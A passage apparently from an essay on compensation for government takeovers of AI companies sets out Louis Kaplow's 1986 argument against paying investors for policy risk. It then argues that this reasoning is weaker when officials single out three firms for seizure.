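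Louis Kaplow, another law professor, challenged the case for payment in 1986, arguing that a change in government policy is a risk like any other. Nobody compensates A's investors if B releases a better model, and this encourages them to choose their investments carefully. They can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. They may also have paid less for their shares because of the risk. If fear of a half-price takeover had already lowered A's value from $1.5 trillion to $1.24 trillion, investors who bought at the lower price and then received $1.5 trillion would gain $260 billion at taxpayers' expense.

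Kaplow's argument works well for a safety rule that applies to every AI company, since investors can expect such rules and spread the risk. It is less convincing when the government picks three companies and takes them. Officials can increase the risk of a taking by deciding to act, and they have more reason to act if they don't have to pay for the companies. The risk is also harder to spread, because founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company and no private insurer could cover a loss of $1.5 trillion.
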